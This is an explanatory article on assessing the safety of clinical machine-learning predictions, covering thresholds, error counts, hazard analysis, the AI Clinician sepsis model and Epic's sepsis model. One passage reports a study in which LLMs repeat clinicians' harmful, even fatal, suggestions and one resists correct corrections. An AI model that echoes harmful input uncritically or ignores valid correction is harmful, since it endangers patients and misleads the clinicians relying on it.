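# Safety assessment of clinical machine learning predictions: identifying dangerous cases and checking that they are handled safely

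## How a prediction reaches a patient and when it becomes dangerous

Safety assessment of clinical machine learning predictions means finding which outputs of a medical prediction tool could seriously harm a patient and checking that the hospital handles those cases safely. In machine learning, developers give a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. Hospitals use the resulting models to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), look for bleeding on brain scans and suggest doses. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in free text, now also advise clinicians. A clinical prediction is any model output about a patient that can influence care, such as a risk score, an image reading, a diagnosis or a recommended action.

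### From data to action

In an invented example, a hospital runs 10,000 chest X-rays through a sorting tool. Of these, 200 show a finding that needs action the same day, such as a lung that has collapsed under pressure. Those 200 patients are the critical cases. The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

One of the patients is a woman who arrives short of breath. The X-ray machine produces an image and the hospital network passes it to the tool. Its model turns the image into a score, an estimated probability that the image shows a critical finding. Software compares the score with a threshold, which the hospital has set at 2%. If the score reaches 2%, the software sends a message and moves the image to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist opens it, agrees that the lung has collapsed and phones the emergency doctor, who puts in a drain.

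Any of these steps can fail. The input may differ from the data the model was trained on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-scan system that worked well on images from one make of scanner but not on those from another. The patient may also have a disease that the model was never trained to detect. *Big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Auger, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that finds the faintest bleed around the brain but misses a large tumour. Some models also report a low risk with high confidence when important data are missing. Challen and colleagues recommend that the software withhold its output in that situation, a design known as selective prediction.

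The later steps have little to do with the model. A correct flag doesn't help if nobody reads it in time. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a document from an international forum of device regulators, classifies both delayed and wrong information as hazards. The clinician may also dismiss the flag, or agree with it and do the wrong thing. Sometimes the clinician's action hides the model's error. If a model wrongly predicts a poor outlook for a cancer patient, doctors may choose comfort care over treatment that could cure the patient, and the death then makes the prediction look correct in the records.

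Choosing the threshold involves a judgement about harm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that it should rest on medical rather than statistical arguments. Acting at a probability of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t needless interventions for each needed one. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations per malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations) to 40% (up to 1.5). By the same formula, the invented hospital's 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 needless urgent reads for each critical film.

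### Counting the errors

At that threshold, the invented tool flags 1,170 films, of which 190 are critical and 980 are not. It leaves 8,830 films unflagged, and ten of those are critical. The standard measures can all be calculated from these counts, except for calibration, which requires the scores themselves.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that have the condition | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
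| False negative | A critical film that the tool does not flag | 10 films |
| False positive | A non-critical film that the tool flags | 980 films |
| Sensitivity | Share of critical films that the tool flags | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-critical films that the tool leaves unflagged | 8,820 of 9,800, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged films that are critical | 190 of 1,170, or 16% |
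| Calibrated probability | A stated probability that matches how often the event happens among similar cases | Of 500 films with a score of 4%, 20 turn out to be critical |

Changing a test's cut-off to raise its sensitivity usually lowers its specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a prostate cancer test in 2,162 men. The test divides the blood level of a protein by the volume of the prostate. A cut-off of 0.08 gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6% but reduced specificity to 3%, so almost every man without the cancer would have gone on to a biopsy. A cut-off of 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%. No cut-off eliminates both missed cancers and false alarms, so somebody has to decide which error harms patients more.

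Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the invented tool moves to an intensive care unit where 1,000 of 10,000 films are critical, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same (in practice they can shift too). It now flags 950 critical films and 900 others, so its positive predictive value rises from 16% to 51%. Radiologists would find it much more trustworthy, but it would miss 50 critical films where it used to miss ten. Challen and colleagues cite a case of the opposite drift, in which a model for acute kidney injury gave more false alarms as the condition became less common.

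Miscalibration causes harm when it puts a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 23% more had malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. A woman with a predicted risk of 9% may well have had a real risk above the 10% cut-off, yet the rule would have favoured the less extensive operation. In that test, the model classed 316 women as low risk, and 20 of them had cancer.

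Accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, is close to useless for rare conditions. The invented tool is right on 9,010 films, or 90.1%. A program that never flags anything would be right on 9,800, or 98%, and would miss all 200 critical patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the rarer the event, the easier it is to score well by calling everyone low risk.

An LLM that answers in sentences may give no score to compare with a threshold. Its mistakes are either errors of omission, where the advice leaves out a needed action, or errors of commission, where it recommends a harmful one. A clinician has to read the text to tell whether it contains either kind of error.

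### Three ways to use the same tool

How an error affects a patient depends on who, if anyone, reviews the output before it takes effect. IMDRF grades software by its autonomy, and three of its grades match the main ways hospitals use prediction tools. A tool can advise a clinician, who considers its output in every case. It can sort results, filtering out normal ones by itself and passing abnormal ones to a clinician. Or it can act alone, with no person involved before the output takes effect, as when software controls drug delivery. IMDRF also lists a supervised grade, where the output takes effect without approval while someone watches and can stop it. For safety purposes, this is close to acting alone, since preventing harm depends on that person noticing an error in time.

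Sorting is already in commercial use. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that in September 2026 Vara's breast screening software gained a European certification that lets it report normal exams in 32 countries without a radiologist directly reviewing them.

Suppose the tool gives the breathless woman's film a score of 0.7%, although her lung has collapsed. If the tool only advises, a radiologist still reads the film and can overrule the score, but a reassuring number may make the radiologist look less carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. If the tool sorts, it releases the film, meaning that no clinician reviews it. This is an unsafe release, and the next chance to find the collapse comes when she gets worse. If the tool acts alone, it might also close the urgent request and start her discharge.

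A sorting tool's 980 false positives all go to a radiologist, who can correct them, though this takes time and delays care for other patients. Nobody reviews its ten false negatives, and a missed collapsed lung can kill the patient. When the tool acts alone, nobody reviews the false positives either, so a patient may get a drug or a procedure for a disease they don't have.

A sorting tool's coverage is the share of all cases it decides without sending them to a clinician, here 8,830 of 10,000, or 88%. Its missed-critical rate is the number of unsafe releases divided by the number of critical cases, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Dividing the same ten films by the 8,830 releases gives 0.1%, which looks far more reassuring even though the tool missed one critical patient in twenty. Many tools can also defer a case to ordinary review when it is neither clearly normal nor urgent.

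### Error, hazard and harm

An error is a wrong output, such as 0.7% for a patient with a collapsed lung. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a sorting tool that can keep critical films away from radiologists. Harm is what happens to the patient. IMDRF uses the usual device-safety definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It also asks manufacturers to consider indirect harm, such as a bias that makes a hospital's decisions worse without injuring any identifiable person.

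Someone usually has a chance to catch an error before it harms a patient. The expected number of injured patients is roughly the number of dangerous errors, times the share that nobody catches, times the share of uncaught errors that cause injury. Suppose the invented tool advises radiologists, who catch eight of its ten misses, and half of the uncaught misses cause injury. The expected number of injured patients is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the same model is used to sort films instead, nobody reads the ten it missed, and the expected number is 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5.

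The catch rate in that sum has to come from the films that the tool misses, which may be harder than average for people too. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America about a Danish study, includes a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman that both the AI tool and the radiology report missed. A radiologist who catches 95% of all critical findings might catch far fewer of those that the tool misses.

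Official incident records also show many faults and few injuries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration for 691 devices. Of these, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death, and all 489 came from 36 of the devices. These records are weak evidence because an injury is reported only if someone connects it with the software, which may never happen if no clinician looked at the film.

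### Why fewer errors can mean more danger

Auger and colleagues give a simple example in which an algorithm classifies 99% of cases correctly and human readers classify 96% correctly. If the algorithm's 1% of errors are fatal and the humans' 4% are benign, the algorithm is more dangerous even though it is more accurate. In 1,000 cases, the algorithm's errors would lead to ten deaths, while the human readers would make 40 harmless errors.

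The Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), found a milder version of this in real films. It compared a commercial tool with the original radiology reports on X-rays of 1,961 patients from four hospitals, 1,231 of them abnormal. With the tool set to the same sensitivity as the reports, 87.2%, each missed 158 abnormal films. A radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether the tool or the report had made them. A miss was "critical" if, for example, the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once. The tool had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14. The reports had more trivial misses, 100 against 80.

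The tool's critical misses fell to the level of the radiologists' reports only when the researchers raised its sensitivity to 95.4%. At that setting it would have missed about 57 abnormal films, so it had to miss roughly a third as many as the radiologists to be no more dangerous than they were. Over part of the range between the earlier setting and this one, it missed fewer abnormal films than the radiologists but more critical findings. The counts are small and one radiologist did the grading, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

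In the RSNA release, Louis Plesner attributes this to radiologists reading a film in light of the patient's situation, which the tool does not do. Training probably contributes too. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison in which dermatologists over-diagnosed malignancy in moles that were hard to classify, which lowered their measured accuracy but made them safer. Training a model to be right as often as possible does not encourage the same caution unless its developers also penalise missed cancers more heavily than false alarms.

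### What an assessor has to find out

An assessor therefore has to start by identifying which predictions are dangerous, not from an error rate, because the share of critical cases missed can't be calculated without a list of those cases. The assessor then judges how dangerous each one is, since a missed collapsed lung should count for more than a missed rib fracture. After that, the assessor checks whether the system sends the dangerous cases to a person, and finally whether that person acts correctly and in time.

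Hospitals can easily stop before the end of that list. In the invented hospital, the tool flags 190 of the 200 critical films. Suppose radiologists open 180 of those the same day, and 170 of those patients get the right treatment in time. Thirty patients then go without timely care, but a test of the model alone would find only the ten whose films it didn't flag.

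## Finding the predictions that could injure a patient

Assessors search for dangerous predictions in two ways. One is hazard analysis, in which clinicians and safety engineers list the ways a patient could be injured, the causes of those injuries, and the barriers that should prevent them. The other is an error search, in which assessors run the model on cases with known answers and look for patterns in its errors.

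An assessor needs both methods because each finds problems that the other can't. Suppose the invented hospital's network sometimes drops X-rays taken at night. Testing the model on stored films wouldn't reveal this, because every stored film got through. An engineer who followed a film through the hospital would soon ask whether any get lost. Now suppose the model also does badly on patients with curved spines. Experienced radiologists might never think to list that as a hazard, and only the pattern of the model's mistakes would reveal it.

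### Listing hazards, causes and barriers

A hazard analysis needs a map of the clinical workflow. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) mapped the workflow for a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). The doctor proposes a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show the recommendation first, but the team chose this order so that a later trial could measure how far the model changes doctors' minds, including through automation bias. Using the map, they identified a sudden change in vasopressor dose as a major hazard and redesigned the model to reduce it.

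With a map in hand, a team can carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method borrowed from engineering. The team takes each step in turn and asks how it could fail, why, what would happen to the patient and what would catch the failure. Three rows for the invented X-ray tool might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Possible cause | Effect on the patient | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
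| Network passes the film to the tool | Film never arrives | Fault during night-time maintenance | Nobody reads the film until someone asks for it | Daily count of films sent and received |
| Model scores the film | Score below 2% for a collapsed lung | Most collapsed lungs in the training films already had a drain, and the model learned to recognise drains | Unsafe release | None |
| Software messages a radiologist | Message goes to someone off duty | Out-of-date rota | Treatment starts hours late | Second message after ten minutes |

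Teams often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can mislead, because a fatal failure (10) that is rare (1) and fairly easy to detect (3) scores 30, the same as a nuisance (2) that is common (5) and just as easy to detect (3). Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, recommend FMEA for medical AI but warn that its results can be hard to reproduce and incomplete. They value it for making people think through what could go wrong and don't treat a finished table as proof that a tool is acceptable. Manufacturers need some analysis of this kind because ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, calls for one.

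A bow-tie diagram shows more clearly than a table when several failures depend on the same safeguard. The team writes the event it fears in the middle, in this case the release of a critical film without review. Causes go on the left, and the team marks the barriers that could prevent the event on the line from each cause, such as software that rejects films from an unfamiliar machine. Consequences go on the right, along with recovery barriers that could still limit the harm. For example, an emergency doctor might examine the patient and ask for an urgent read anyway, or a radiologist might reread the released films the next morning. The team then asks what each barrier depends on. If the emergency doctor has already seen "no critical finding" on the screen, that barrier is weaker than it looks, because the error that released the film has also reassured the doctor.

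The next step is to turn hazards into something a developer can test. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for this from the University of York. The team defines what the machine learning component does within the larger system, writes safety requirements for it, and gathers evidence on the data, the training, the test results and the deployment. This evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency brake, lists 34 pieces of evidence.

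For the invented hospital, the hazard is that the tool releases a critical film. The hospital might decide that the tool may release at most one in 100 critical films. The model would then need a sensitivity of at least 99% for critical findings at the 2% threshold, both overall and on films from each of the hospital's X-ray machines. The tool's actual sensitivity is 95%, so it fails the requirement, and everyone can see which hazard the failure relates to.

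*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. The requirements are only as complete as the list of hazards they are based on, because AMLAS can't identify hazards that people missed.

### The AI Clinician and four unsafe choices

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the method to the AI Clinician, a real medical model that some of them had built earlier. It recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose for a patient with sepsis in intensive care. AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples, but the AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from records of past treatment which choices lead to the highest total reward. The team therefore applied the principles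 of AMLAS rather than every step. The AI Clinician's reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died, so it did not mark any particular dose as dangerous.

Experts disagree on the best way to treat sepsis, and no realistic simulator exists for testing limits without risk to patients. The team therefore used published research and expert clinicians' opinions to write four scenarios of too little or too much of either treatment. They then looked for these scenarios in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

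| Unsafe choice | Patient's condition | Data points with that condition | Clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mm Hg or less and central venous pressure of 5 mm Hg or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
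| D. Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL an hour | Mean arterial pressure of at least 75 mm Hg, more than 10 L of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of at least 15 mm Hg | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates whether the patient is short of fluid.

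The paper reports that clinicians made one of these choices at 21,489 data points (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician made one at 20,079. The table's four counts for clinicians add up to exactly 1,000 more than the reported total, possibly because some choices fall under two scenarios or because one of the figures is a misprint. The AI Clinician did significantly better than the clinicians in every scenario except C, but the statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats the data points as independent when many come from the same patient.

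The researchers then changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the model. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The model's unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure the original would have left untreated.

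Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, fewer than 6% of those the original model made. The gain was modest because a penalty discourages a choice without ruling it out. A hospital that wanted no unsafe recommendations could add a few lines of ordinary software to check each recommendation against the four limits and block any that broke one. The software wouldn't provide an alternative dose, so a clinician would have to choose it.

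Retraining also lowered the model's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians' own treatment scored 0. This value is an estimate of the total reward, not the survival rate, if doctors had followed the model. It is calculated from the records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. The researchers expected the value to fall even if patients did equally well, because they scored the retrained model with the harsher reward, which included the penalties. Scoring both versions with the original reward would show whether the penalty made treatment less effective. Without that comparison, the two numbers are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that safety improved with no loss of performance. The large gap between the model and experienced intensive care doctors is another reason to distrust the estimate.

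### Do the four scenarios identify real danger?

Doctors don't agree on the pressure at which low blood pressure becomes dangerous, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient lacks, as Festor and colleagues concede. They repeated the comparison over a range of blood-pressure limits, and the model's count stayed lower in every scenario except C, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of limit. The doubt about central venous pressure remains, and scenarios C and D both rely on that measure.

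Missing context is a more serious problem. A clinician may leave low blood pressure untreated because the patient is dying and receiving comfort care, or may raise the pressure on purpose, for example when arteries in the brain have gone into spasm after a bleed. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but expect some remained.

The figure for scenario A suggests that context matters a great deal. Intensive care staff are unlikely to have wrongly neglected more than half of the low readings. The patients whose low readings staff did not act on had lower organ failure scores and lower levels of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may have just been monitoring the low readings because these patients otherwise looked fairly well.

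The original model's advantage over clinicians comes to 1,410 choices. That advantage would disappear if reviewers found good reasons in the records for about that many of the choices that clinicians made and the model didn't. The scenarios therefore don't establish that the model is safer than doctors, but they are still useful as a list of recommendations that deserve a second look. Other researchers have used simulations to test whether clinicians reject unsafe sepsis advice.

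A model is still needed because the scenarios don't specify every safe dose. They cover only choices that most doctors would call dangerous, and at most 158,028 of the 984,269 data points (16%) meet the conditions for any of them. Everywhere else, all 25 dose combinations pass, and the model has to choose between them. For at least 84% of the data points, the list therefore gives an assessor no way to spot a dangerous dose. Festor and colleagues name some hazards they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. To find hazards that no expert has named, an assessor has to look at what the model gets wrong.

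### Reading the mistakes one by one

Liu and colleagues describe an audit for finding these predictions. The auditor can be the developer, who can change the model, or a hospital, which can only change how staff use it. Liu and colleagues propose exploring the errors by hand, testing subgroups of patients, and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model fail. An error that recurs under the same conditions is a failure mode, and it matters more than an isolated error because it will keep injuring the same kind of patient. They also count a correct answer as an error if the model reached it for a bad reason. For example, a skin cancer model might rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. It would do well in testing but then miss a melanoma that no surgeon had marked.

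Human errors are a poor guide to where a model will fail. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after the first abnormality. A model always processes the whole image, so even when it is as accurate as a radiologist, it will probably fail on different patients. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an audit by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a model that detects hip fractures. They found several failure modes and a drop in sensitivity at the cut-off the model's developers had fixed in advance.

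An assessor should read the most confident mistakes first, because a rule that sends uncertain cases to a clinician will miss them. The hospital could catch a collapsed lung that the hypothetical tool scored at 1.9% by lowering its threshold slightly, but no practical threshold would catch one scored at 0.01%.

Some confident predictions that are scored as mistakes are actually correct. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) describes a colon biopsy model whose developers examined its most confident false alarms. In several of them, the model was right and the label was wrong. The developers also found that the model had missed cases of lymphocytic and collagenous colitis, two kinds of inflammation on which it needed more training.

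Reading each case also shows whether an error could have affected the patient's care. Evans and Snead cite a test in which Paige Prostate-AI, a tool that looks for prostate cancer in biopsy samples, missed five cancerous samples. Four of those patients had cancer in another sample, and doctors were already monitoring the fifth, so the misses would probably not have changed anyone's care.

### Correcting the dangerous errors automatically

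Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tried to repair serious errors without retraining the model. They distinguish human-like errors, such as confusing two benign skin lesions, from "non-human" ones, such as calling a malignant lesion benign. The second name is misleading for medical images, as they partly acknowledge, because doctors also mistake cancers for harmless lesions. The two categories actually differ in whether the errors confuse benign and malignant lesions.

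One system adds two small models to an image classifier. The first uses the classifier's list of probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. If the first model predicts an error, the second predicts whether the classifier has mistaken a benign condition for a malignant one or vice versa. If the second model predicts that it has, the system changes the answer to the most probable diagnosis in the other category.

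On 1,512 skin images, the errors that crossed the line fell by 34.1%, from 220 to 145. The paper presents this as a gain in safety, but the breakdown of those errors does not support that conclusion.

| Errors that crossed the line | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign called malignant | 55 | 52 |
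| Prostate: malignant called benign | 136 | 115 |

In the skin images, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Missed cancers rose by three, or one for every 26 false alarms avoided. That increase could be due to chance, but the result is not evidence that patients with skin cancer would be safer. The prostate images are more encouraging, with 21 fewer missed cancers.

The method also does little to catch the most confident mistakes. The added models receive only the classifier's probabilities, so they can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one with the same probabilities. On the prostate images, the error detector scored 0.09 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sending suspect images to a doctor would be safer than switching the answer, which can turn a correctly detected cancer into a missed one. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates suggest human review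 of ambiguous cases as future work.

### Changing the case

In a stress test, the assessor looks for errors that the stored cases don't contain. The assessor takes a case that the model gets right, changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and runs it again. In the invented hospital, the assessor might slightly darken each of the 190 correctly flagged critical films, tilt it by a few degrees or crop out the printed letters at its edge. If 12 of the darkened films drop below the 2% threshold, the tool would have missed those 12 patients if the radiographer had chosen a different exposure.

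A similar test applies to inputs unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to say which cases count as unfamiliar in complex medical data, and that a difference too small for a person to notice can cause a catastrophic failure. An assessor can't list every unfamiliar input, so it is more practical to try some plausible ones, such as a child's X-ray in a tool for adults or a blood test with half the values missing. A tool built for selective prediction should withhold its output on most of them.

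An assessor can test an LLM by changing what the clinician says about the patient. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Each model answered from the case alone, and again after reading a simulated clinician's notes. One version of the notes came from an expert. Another left out the correct diagnosis and proposed plausible but harmful next steps. Independent clinicians had graded the harm these steps could cause, from mild to fatal. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis and ran every case 20 times.

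The misleading notes made the models less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the next steps in the death category at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. The published percentages suggest that this category contained only 27 steps. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

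A model that repeats a harmful suggestion from a clinician's notes may not be copying it. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overall overlap with the harmful suggestions barely rose after it received them, so it would probably have recommended most of those steps anyway. An assessor therefore also needs the model's answers without the clinician's notes, to tell whether the model is copying a harmful step or would recommend it unprompted.

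Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of steps in the death category from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of an expert's helpful suggestions. GPT-4o, however, still repeated 29.6% of the death-category steps. The second remedy was to change the prompt, for instance by adding that the clinician was unsure. This restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models they tried, but GPT-5 still repeated the most dangerous steps about as often as before.

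Models should still take clinicians' input into account. Expert notes raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from the notes. In a separate test, a clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a bad argument 93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%. But when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it changed its diagnosis only 26.3% of the time, down from 86.4%. A stress test that uses only bad suggestions would therefore favor a model that rarely changes its diagnosis, even when the clinician is right.

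### What an average can hide: the Epic sepsis model

A model can have a good overall score and still fail badly in one group of patients, which researchers call hidden stratification. Suppose that 20 of the invented hospital's 200 critical films show a curved spine, and that the tool misses six of those and four of the other 180. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but for patients with curved spines it is 70%. With only 20 films from this group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the assessor would need to collect more such films before reaching a firm conclusion.

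The best-documented medical case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

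In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the figures differ. Epic's developers had defined the start of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team left out the model's scores from after the clinician had acted.

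Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of the total, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic disputed the study. Sixty percent of the missed patients still got antibiotics in time because staff had noticed the illness. A safety assessor should study the other 680 or so, because they got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

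Later studies of the first version mostly supported Michigan's findings. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A study of 77,582 patients, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. A meta-analysis covered by TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the included studies had tested first-generation models.

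That reply has some merit. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

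The newer version still has weaknesses that its averages don't show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At a threshold of 37, the first would have missed many more cases. Even when each site used its own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version, with its scores hidden from clinicians, in the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy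 to tell apart from very sick patients. In the most urgent triage group, where almost one patient in five had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.74. A lower AUROC doesn't prove that the model misses more patients in these groups, so an assessor should also calculate the missed-critical rate in each group at the threshold the hospital will use.

Missing data can remove patients from the results. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but a hospital that reads only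 the headline sensitivity would not know that they had no usable score.

The definition of sepsis also excludes some patients whose sepsis the model missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the records showed a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed a patient's sepsis and the patient was never treated, that patient counts as not having sepsis, and the model's low score counts as correct. To find such patients, an assessor would have to review the charts of people who deteriorated or died after a low score.

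## Grading how much harm a wrong prediction could do

After finding a model's errors, an assessor grades how much harm each could do, which can change how models compare. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five LLMs the same 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, meaning unsupported content, most often a reference that the researchers couldn't verify. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained a hallucination that could change a patient's treatment, such as a confident account of a protocol that doesn't exist. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 73% to 100% across models, but the rate of these clinically important hallucinations ranged only from 10% to 16%, with no clear difference between any two models. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest overall rate would therefore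 mostly be selecting for verifiable references.

The questions were a stress test, since 45 of them were about something fictitious. Allaf and Ozcan also decided for themselves which faults counted as clinical. But few studies grade potential harm at all. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of LLMs that summarise patient records and found only one that analysed the risks to patients.

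### Turning an error into a grade

Reviewers usually start from a published severity scale. Lopez and colleagues tested whether LLMs repeat a clinician's harmful suggestions, and gave their raters the World Health Organization's (WHO) five severity classes. The last column below applies those classes to the invented X-ray tool.

| Class | Meaning | What could follow if the tool releases the film |
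|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no need for treatment | Nobody mentions an old, healed rib fracture |
| Mild | Slight or brief symptoms that need little or no treatment | A patient with a fresh rib fracture gets painkillers a day late |
| Moderate | Symptoms that need further treatment, a longer stay, or some lasting harm | Pneumonia goes untreated for two days |
| Severe | A need for life-saving treatment or major surgery, a shorter life, or major lasting harm | A collapsed lung worsens until the patient needs resuscitation |
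| Death | The error causes or hastens death | The pressure from a collapsed lung stops the heart |

*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, which builds on WHO's scheme, notes that definitions of severity vary greatly and that earlier systems tended to neglect psychological harm. An assessor therefore can't assume that "severe" means the same thing in two studies.

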